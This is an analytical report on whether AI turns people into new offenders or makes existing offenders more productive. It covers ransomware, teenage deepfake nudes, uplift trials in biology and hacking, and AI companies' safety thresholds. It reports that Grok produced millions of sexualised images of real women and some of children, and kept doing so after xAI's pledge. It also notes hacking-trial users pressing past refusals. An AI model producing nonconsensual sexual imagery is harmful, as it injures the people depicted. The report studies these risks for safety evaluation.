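AI could create new offenders even if it only helped people who already have some skills. Some people can write malware but cannot break into a network, while others can do both but have nobody to sort through the stolen files. If they cannot find partners, an AI model that fills the missing roles turns them into capable offenders.

The size of this effect depends on how hard it was to find partners. Suppose an attack needs three skills, and 900 would-be offenders have one skill each, with 300 people per skill. Every crew of three carries out one attack a year. AI then supplies the two skills each person lacks, so each can carry out one attack a year alone.

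| Before AI | Attacks before | Attacks after | New offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in ten has found partners | 30 | 900 | 810 |
| Everyone has found partners | 300 | 900 | 0 |

In the first case, the 90 people who already had partners go from 30 attacks to 90, and newcomers account for the other 810. In the second, the whole increase comes from existing offenders becoming more productive. The same AI model therefore creates many new offenders in one case and none in the other. Both increases are too large, because the example assumes that everybody who can attack does so.

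Ransomware is probably closer to the second case, because forums, access sellers and ransomware services had already made it fairly easy to find partners. A political activist has fewer places to look. Criminals will work with strangers for a share of the money, but the hacktivist would have had to find skilled people who supported the cause and were willing to risk prison for it.

Human partners also expect a share of the money, and they may cheat or talk to the police. An AI agent needs no share, but using one creates records, and the company that runs the model may notice the activity. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation described in its September report and shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. Attackers who use stolen access to AI models avoid some of this risk.

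AI is a poor substitute for the people who handle the money. CloudSEK and the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs traced payments from Aur0ra's victims and found that each was split in two, with the smaller share between 21% and 46%. Several payments then passed through the same laundering network. The Aur0ra affiliate could plan an attack with Cursor but still depended on other people to get paid. The hacktivist didn't need this help because the purpose of the attack was to publish the data.

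## Sexual image abuse: an offence reduced to one step

If AI creates many new offenders in any type of crime, it should do so in sexual image abuse. Making a fake nude image of a classmate involves only one technically difficult step, and AI apps and websites now do that step for anyone with an ordinary photo of the victim. The offender also usually doesn't want money, whereas an intruder who uses AI agents to break into a company still has to turn the access into money.

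### What the offence used to take

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey of adults in several countries, defines this kind of abuse as taking, creating or sharing intimate images without consent, or threatening to share them. Before AI, an offender who wanted to misuse a real image usually had to be trusted with it, steal it or film in secret. Offenders could also fake an image, but a realistic fake took a lot of time and technical skill, according to *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a report from the American child-protection charity Thorn. People without the skill had to find someone to do the editing for them.

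| Step | Before AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Get a photo of the victim | Social media, a class group chat | The same |
| Make a convincing fake | Editing skill and time, or a paid editor | An app or website |
| Share it | A phone | The same |

Suppose a teenager manages the first and last steps 95% of the time but can make a convincing fake only 5% of the time. About 4.5% of attempts succeed. A tool that raises the middle step to 95% raises the overall success rate to 86%. AI help leaves this teenager with no difficult steps, whereas it still left the novice in the ransomware example with three.

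The victim also doesn't have to do anything for the offence to succeed, whereas a ransomware victim has to agree to pay. Offenders have no proceeds to launder unless they sell the images or use them for blackmail.

Offenders often don't have to search for a target either. The Korea Times' *Deepfake crisis at schools (1)* (2024) reports an analysis of 105 South Korean court rulings since June 2020, which found that offender and victim knew each other in 62.9% of cases. One teacher quoted in the article was certain that a student had made the fakes of her, because the photo had only appeared in a class group chat, but police never identified the culprit.

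### Who makes the images

Survey estimates of how many young Americans make such images vary widely. The surveys include Thorn's, Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) and Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026).

| Survey | Sample | Date | Made images | Were depicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 | September to October 2024 | 2% | 6% |
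| Common Sense Media | 1,314 people aged 13 to 17 | Autumn 2025 | 8% | About 5% |
| Steel | 557 people aged 13 to 17 | Published March 2026 | 55% | 36% |

Much of the disagreement over how many people make these images comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Thorn asked only about fake nudes of other people. Common Sense Media counted any sexual content made with AI, including images of fictional characters and of the teenagers themselves, and Steel included images made with the subject's consent. But 36% of Steel's respondents said that someone had made an image of them without consent, which is six times Thorn's figure. Use of the tools may have grown between the surveys, but probably not by that much. Relying on Steel's numbers would be unwise until another survey finds something similar.

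Thorn's question comes closest to measuring the offence, though the 2% who reported it were only 24 people. Among those aged 13 to 17 the share was 1%, which would be ten makers in a school of 1,000. The true figure may be higher, since people are reluctant to admit to making these images. Some of the 24 said they acted out of curiosity, others said they did it on a dare, and a 14-year-old boy said he wanted revenge for bullying. They found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media.

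Many more teenagers see this material than make it. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated, most of them by accident. The survey also reports that 63% said the content showed themselves or people they knew, but this group includes teenagers who had made nothing and only knew someone who had, so the figure does not describe makers alone.

School cases suggest that one maker can have many victims. In October 2023, male students at a New Jersey high school made fake images of more than 30 female classmates, according to Common Sense Media. *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) describes a South Korean case from May 2026 in which a student allegedly used photos of three classmates.

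South Korean police arrested 573 people for deepfake sex crimes from January to November 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. The police counted 463 of them as teenagers, including 94 children aged 10 to 13. Police had arrested 963 people by April 2025, but that total is less useful for counting people who made the videos because the crackdown also covered those who possessed or watched them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*.

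### New offenders or a new method?

The best test would be the share of suspects with an earlier record of image abuse, but the published police figures don't include it. AP's *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* comes closest. It covers rulings on 87 people indicted since 2021 and reports that judges tended to give first-time offenders lighter sentences. Some of the 87 were therefore first offenders, but the article doesn't give the number.

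Age is indirect evidence of whether the suspects are new offenders, as it was for the Kia thefts. A 12-year-old has had little time to build a history of sexual offending, and few children that age could have edited a photo convincingly without AI. However, teenagers could already abuse images before AI by passing on a real nude or secretly filming someone, and some of the suspects may have done so.

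Perhaps people who would have used a hidden camera now use an app. Figures in The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025) and Yoon's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double* (2025) partly test this. The number of South Korean teenagers accused of sex crimes related to illegal filming rose from 1,040 in 2022 to 1,372 in 2024, while the number accused of deepfake crimes rose from 52 to 548.

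If these are separate counts, both offences grew, and there is no sign that teenagers were switching from one to the other. But the larger count may include the deepfake cases, in which case the remaining offences fell by 164, from 988 to 824. That fall is about a third of the 496 additional deepfake suspects, so on the simplest reading up to a third of the increase could be a change of method, and the rest would still be new offending.

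The increase also partly reflects police effort. South Korean police received an average of 1.85 reports of deepfake crimes a day before they stepped up enforcement in 2024, and 6.98 a day afterwards. Victims may have become more willing to report, or police more willing to record their reports.

The view that AI makes existing offenders more productive fits adults better. In a survey described in PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, perpetrators most often targeted current or former sexual partners. Someone who targets a former partner may already have real intimate images of them and other ways to harm them. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, a study led by Monash University criminologist Asher Flynn, draws on interviews with 10 perpetrators and 15 victims. One man had altered real sexual images of a woman to make them look worse. Another had shared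 fakes of his ex-partner on WhatsApp and had been tempted to use pornography sites to damage her career. AI may have given men like these another method for abuse they could already carry out.

A schoolboy whose classmate has never sent anyone a nude has no real image to misuse, and before AI he probably couldn't have faked one. Sexual image abuse by teenagers is therefore probably the clearest case so far of AI creating new offenders, although the evidence on how teenagers behaved before these tools is indirect. Booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, also created new offenders, mostly among gamers.

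A Seoul police officer quoted in The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) says that young deepfake suspects, like many booter customers, often say they did not realise they were committing a serious offence. Suspects have a reason to say that, and 80% of respondents to Thorn's survey thought it was illegal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another minor. Young people might know that something is illegal and still not expect anyone to treat it as a crime, so legal warnings alone may be less effective than they were for booters.

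### People who sell the images

The forum posts that Hughes and colleagues studied include an advert from the second quarter of 2023 offering to make a nude image of any girl for $1, with ten pictures for $8 and 90 for $75. The seller claimed to have created the AI with three partners.

The price suggests that AI had removed much of the labour, since hardly anyone would spend an hour editing a photo for a dollar. A seller who already made fakes by hand could serve many more customers with AI, which is a productivity effect. The advert doesn't show whether this seller had made fakes before. A team that entered the business because of AI would be new suppliers, like the British ransomware seller. In either case, a customer who could not have made or afforded a fake before is a new entrant.

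Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time to see how well AI safeguards work. If anyone can get the images from an ordinary chatbot, few people will pay a specialist, and the price should fall. But it could also fall because more sellers compete or computing gets cheaper, so it would be a rough measure at best.

In the survey that PsyPost describes, only 12% of people who had created sexual deepfakes said they did it for financial gain. Much of the money probably goes to the businesses behind the apps. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) cites investigations that found more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and reports that commercial tools promoted on mainstream platforms have reached millions of users. The number of users doesn't measure how many people made an image of a real person, or how often.

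The targets have changed as the tools have spread. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, found that 55.78% of the people depicted were not celebrities, and describes this as a shift away from a practice centred on the famous. Adverts for fakes of ordinary people can appeal to more than the fans of film stars, because almost everyone knows somebody they could target. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post that asks readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour or a girl they know without clothes.

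### Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photos in public. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in real photos or put them in bikinis. Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a 14-fold increase. It estimated that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January as sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images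 of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000 over the same period.

These estimates count images, not all of which showed real people. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center did not examine users' requests, so it could not distinguish altered photos from pictures of invented people. Many of the images showed women in swimwear or underwear and may have been legal in some places.

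The number of people responsible is also unclear. The 1.8 million images could have come from 180,000 users making ten each or 18,000 making 100 each. Many people may have tried the feature once, or a smaller group may have used it constantly, but a large crowd is more likely because the feature was free and widely publicised.

Most of these users could probably have made the images with other apps, so in the strict sense Grok created few new entrants. Those who had never used such an app before Grok had lacked the interest to look for one or had not known where to look. On X, they saw others making the images openly and could copy them without leaving the site. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The tools had been available for years but became more visible and convenient, so counting the people able to use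 them would not have predicted the surge.

### What restrictions achieved

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

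The fall suggests that many users had only a casual interest, like the booter customers who gave up when a website moved. But the number might have fallen anyway, because the novelty was wearing off and public anger was growing. Some users may also have moved to services the restrictions did not cover, such as Grok's own app and website, where people could make sexual images in private and researchers could not count them. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that people had used the app to generate sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity.

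The restrictions also did not fully work. In February, a Reuters investigation found that Grok still made sexualised images of real people, even when told that those people had not consented. InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026) mentions the investigation in covering a British MP's lawsuit against xAI. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on Grok's platform, though hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones.

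An incomplete restriction can still prevent offences by people who are not very determined. Thorn's young makers found their tools through app stores and ordinary searches, so removing the apps from those places might deter people like them. It would do little to stop someone set on hurting a former partner, who has reason to keep looking.

Restrictions on tools also come too late for existing victims. The Korea Times reports that an official from South Korea's internet regulator told a forum in August 2026 that overseas sites rarely remove images when asked. The regulator can ask Korean internet providers to block the pages, but the images may stay online and people can keep sharing them from servers abroad.

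## Controlled trials with novices in biology and hacking

A randomised trial can show what people given AI could have done without it, at least on average. Arrest figures, banned accounts and recovered logs do not show this, because they describe only people who have already used AI or committed an offence. In a trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with an AI model or without one, usually with internet access alone, then set everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment should give the two groups about the same mix of talent, education and patience, so if one group does much better, the model is the likely reason.

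"Uplift study" is a looser term. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it doesn't specify how researchers ran a study, what they estimated or which way the effect went. Studies of AI help for beginners in biology and hacking range from a randomised trial with 153 people to one student's record of her own progress.

If more people finish a task with AI than without it, AI has enabled some who would otherwise have failed to complete it. They are potential new offenders, though a trial can't show whether they would want to commit the crime. If the same number finish but sooner, AI has made them more productive.

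Trials matter most for biological weapons, because so few people have used them that there is no crime rate to track and there are hardly any past offenders who could become more productive. The main concern is newcomers, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

By early 2025, AI models scored very well on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

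### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Active Site, the research organisation behind the trial, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in an equipped laboratory on tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instructions. One group could search the internet but not use AI tools. The other could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

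The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people without AI did so, and four of the 77 with it. The trial's planners had expected far more, as had the experts and experienced forecasters whom they surveyed:

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
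| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This measure shows no sign that AI helped novices finish who would otherwise have failed. But with only nine successes in total, the estimate is very imprecise. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

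People with AI did get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference of about ten people. Those who succeeded with AI also did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance in the full sample, but was significant among the 128 people who attended regularly (80% against 63%). For this one task, AI probably helped some people succeed who would otherwise have failed, and saved time for others.

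AI helped less with assembling DNA. People with AI requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. The internet group did better on only one of the 22 steps, the final step of this task. As in the ransomware example, help with the early steps made little difference to how many people finished.

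After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The result suggests that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, which is a modest benefit. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so there may be no benefit at all.

Participants' accounts also suggest that the models were of limited use. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Between week two and the last week, people with AI lowered their ratings of how much it had helped them, while people without it became surer that it would have helped. Heavy users of the models were no more successful at growing cells than light users.

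A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. An effect on rarer successes would be even harder to detect. For example, if AI raised the share of novices who could finish a difficult procedure from one in 1,000 to one in 100, there would still be a 46% chance (0.99⁷⁷) that nobody in a group of 77 people with AI finished. Yet that tenfold increase would be alarming if many people wanted to misuse the skill.

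A large uplift in the laboratory might produce a smaller increase in the number of attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles, and some of the people who might cause an outbreak already have it.

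### A task that was too easy

A trial can show little about the effect of AI if almost everyone fails the task, or if most people can do it without AI. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the second problem. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had about three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

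On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, as did one of the five without it. The difference is large, but chance could easily explain it. If four of the ten were going to succeed whatever tools they had, a random split would put at least three of those four in the AI group 26% of the time.

One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four of five with AI and two of five without. (The paper reports three of five without AI, which doesn't match its account of the attempts.) Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so some successes in either group might not have happened without that help.

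The pilot was more useful for showing how AI help goes wrong. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should concentrate on how AI helps and where it fails, because they will rarely be large enough for a statistical test. That is reasonable advice for a study of ten people, but observation alone can't establish how many of them would have failed without the model.

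### Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out

AI has a much larger effect when the task is to produce a document or an answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares non-experts who wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan of those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

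AISI reports an odds ratio of 4.7 but not the two success rates behind it, so readers can't tell how many people succeeded. AI could have raised the success rate from 1% to 4.5%, with nearly everyone still failing, or from 50% to 82%, with most people succeeding.

UK AISI adds that in its internal studies, novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't report results for a group without AI. The most determined novices may have both used the model more and worked harder in the lab, so the link between use and success might not show that the model helped.

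Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to do a longer task with or without AI, and some of these tasks took up to 13 hours.

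The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is also a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times. Most of the extra correct answers were to questions these novices would otherwise have got wrong, so AI did more than save them time. About five in six answers were still wrong with AI.

Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. On a virology test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

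The models often did better alone than with a novice. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone and novices using them scored 25%. Novices who relied more on the models tended to do better, so some novices were probably overruling correct answers. An AI agent that works alone on a computer avoids this loss, but in a laboratory somebody still has to do the work by hand.

AI made no clear difference to one long virology task, in which people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Some participants had received incomplete instructions. Zhang and colleagues had also given everyone the key research paper, and they suspect that most of the benefit of AI would have been in finding it. If they are right, a well-chosen document can sometimes replace an AI model, and the size of the uplift depends on what people without AI have to work with.

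*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts Zhang and colleagues' study with Active Site's and suggests that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but the two studies also count success differently. Active Site's main measure required participants to complete three tasks in a row, whereas Zhang and colleagues scored each task separately. Someone with a 17% chance of completing each of three unrelated tasks will complete all three only 0.5% of the time. A single laboratory task, such as growing cells, is a fairer comparison. AI raised success at that task from 55% to 69%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.8, still well below the 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' study.

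### Biologists with doctorates

The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Both laboratory trials recruited only novices, so they can't test this properly. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed AI's effect on participants' ability to grow cells, but none of the participants had much experience.

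AI companies have tested more qualified people, but only on written tasks. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

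| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, but every plan had critical errors. The best plan had two, and 10 of the 12 participants made at least four. AI improved the plans but did not enable anyone to complete the task, even on paper.

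These averages are rough. Plans written with Opus 4.6 had more errors than plans written with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 participants had four days to use their 16 hours rather than three. A difference of one error between groups this small could also be due to chance.

Small improvements could matter more as the number of errors approaches zero. If errors occurred independently and at random, an average of 6.6 would leave about 0.1% of plans without any, and an average of 4.3 would leave 1.4%. At an average of one, 37% of plans would have none. Real errors are unlikely to be so random, but the calculation shows how a series of models could seem to make little practical difference and then make a large one. (A perfect plan would still be hard to carry out, as Anthropic points out.)

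In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to devise scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. Expert graders found technical gaps in even the best scenarios. Because all ten biologists had the model, the trial did not measure how much it helped. Specialists could consistently write largely feasible scenarios, and Anthropic therefore describes the model as a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities", which is a productivity effect.

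A separate panel of more than a dozen specialists also tested the model. The typical member thought it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Several said it helped most with subjects they knew least about. One warned that they might be overestimating this benefit, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Novices may overestimate AI's help for the same reason.

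### A randomised trial of hacking

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a similar hacking trial for the AI Security Institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical experience, attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of several linked challenges. Half had AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which they used as chatbots.

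Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and five points higher among technical participants. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so even the larger gain could be due to chance. If the gain is real, AI enabled some novices to complete an attack they would otherwise have failed.

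The larger gain for novices is consistent with the chain arithmetic if AI helped with every difficult step of the easiest attack, because technical participants would have had less room to improve. In the harder attacks, some steps were too difficult for both groups. AI helped novices most on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills or enough motivation to keep going.

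Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. Suppose that without AI only the two best novices finish, in four hours each. With AI, those two finish in one hour each, and three weaker novices who would have failed finish in five. The average time falls only from 4 hours to 3.4, even though the two best novices are four times as fast. A measure of speed can therefore understate the productivity effect when AI also enables more people to succeed.

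Safeguards hindered AI users somewhat. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of all AI users, needed at least three follow-up messages. By contrast, about 90% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' biology study showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

RAND, the research organisation that ran the hacking trial, published a follow-up less than a month later. Its researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They gave it simple instructions containing no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the original trial, both novices and technical participants had up to eight hours and almost always failed the harder challenges.

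This test of an agent had no volunteers or control group, but it makes the original result a poor guide to what novices can do now, because an agent does most of the work that a chatbot leaves to its user. The challenges had no defenders to notice and respond to an attack, so success in them doesn't mean that a novice could break into a well-guarded company. The result is consistent, though, with the recovered logs of low-skilled attackers who used agents to break into real companies.

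### Hacking contests

In capture-the-flag contests, players break into practice systems to find a hidden answer. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest run by the training company Hack The Box. About 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 teams without them.

AI seems to have helped weaker teams solve more challenges and stronger teams work faster. AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the other teams overall, but only 1.7 times among the top 5%. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that elite teams with AI completed challenges about four times as fast as elite teams without it. Lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, because they often got stuck in loops. This pattern is much as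 one would expect if AI both brings in newcomers and makes experts more productive.

The contest is weak evidence of either effect, because teams chose whether to use AI. A team that can set up an AI agent may be more skilled or committed than one that can't. The figures for elite teams may also rest on very few cases, since 5% of 120 teams is six.

Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a single beginner, one of the two authors. She was a computer science student with about six years of work experience in IT but had never entered a hacking contest. Using an AI agent, she solved four of five challenges from an Austrian competition. The researchers compared her with 29 people who had tried the same challenges.

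Her results were mixed. She solved the hardest challenge in four hours, compared with an average of nearly eight for the others who solved it. An easier one took her seven hours, compared with an average of less than two, partly because the agent could not use a tool properly and she had to do some of the work by hand. She gave up on the fifth challenge after ten hours and 20 attempts. She usually tried more approaches than the others and spent less time on each, so the agent may have made it easier to recover from failure.

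Nobody knows how she would have done without AI, and she had much more technical experience than most people. Some of the 29 had also used AI in their security work. But she reported that she could now solve beginner-level challenges by herself, which suggests that people may keep the skills AI helps them acquire, an effect that a single session in a laboratory or at a computer would not show. A criminal who learned this way might stay capable after losing access to the model.

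### Paid volunteers and old models

Real offenders might do better than these volunteers. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and did not allow them to study the subject between sessions. They had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work. Someone who badly wanted to make a weapon could spend years on it, practise at home or ask an expert. The hacking trial gave participants only hours, while some criminals in the recovered logs kept their agents running for weeks.

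In other ways the volunteers had an easier task than real offenders would. Active Site gave them an equipped laboratory and materials, and let them attempt the stages separately. A real offender would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention, then join the stages together. The hacking volunteers did not have to choose a victim, avoid arrest or make money from their access. Real beginners may also give up sooner. Active Site paid its 153 participants, and 25 still dropped out or missed too many sessions.

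These differences affect how many people succeed in both groups, but they may not affect both groups equally. Years of practice might help people without AI catch up, or might teach people with AI to use it better. Active Site gave everyone a four-hour lesson in using AI models, which may have been too short to reveal any benefit from learning to use AI better.

The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. GPT-5 came out while the trial was running, so participants had it for only the last two weeks. Schachner and Wachter's student mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025. A trial with 150 people takes months to plan, run and analyse, so it will be hard to publish results on current models while they improve so quickly.

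In June 2026, Anthropic decided to treat a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. Neither laboratory trial tested a model from 2026 or anyone with the resources of such a group.

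## What uplift evaluations should measure

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5 concerned a threshold, a level of ability at which a company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Most thresholds describe both what a model could help someone do and who that person is, which together determine whether the threshold mainly tracks new offenders or the increased productivity of existing ones.

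### Whom the thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, so this threshold measures help to new entrants. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work itself. That expert, though already skilled, would also be a new entrant because they could not have committed the offence without the model.

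A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for hacking by removing bottlenecks to scale, for example by automating whole attacks. The risk OpenAI describes is a greater volume of existing attacks, which is mainly a productivity effect. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) nevertheless said that more people might become able to carry out attacks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties in California and the EU, sorts much the same abilities into three tiers. It specifies that the help with scaling goes to "small organizations". The lowest hacking tier already includes material help to active operations that use known methods, so a model could make an experienced gang much faster and still remain in that tier. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of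 the High threshold, arguing that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates their work.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking doesn't depend on the user's skill. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach it. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI was still using its 2025 thresholds then, though it had said in August that it was rewriting them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

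Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training, and an older version of the policy gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such training. Anthropic revised its separate threshold for novel weapons in May.

In a comparison of company policies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind as referring to "medium resourced" actors. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Resources are different from skill, since a rich beginner and a poor expert need different help.

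Amazon's thresholds for CBRN weapons and hacking both concern non-experts. But its hacking tests, reported in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), measured how much the model improved efficiency, saved time and helped with complex tasks. The paper concludes that the model would not enable "moderately skilled actors" to find and exploit valuable new flaws. Time savings are evidence about productivity, and moderately skilled actors are not the non-experts described in the threshold.

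| Threshold | Who gets the help | Main effect it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic technical background | New entrants |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody | New entrants to a worse offence |
| OpenAI, hacking, High | Small organisations | Productivity |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Anyone | Either |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical training | New entrants |
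| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Actors with medium resources | Either |
| Amazon, CBRN and hacking | Non-experts | New entrants |

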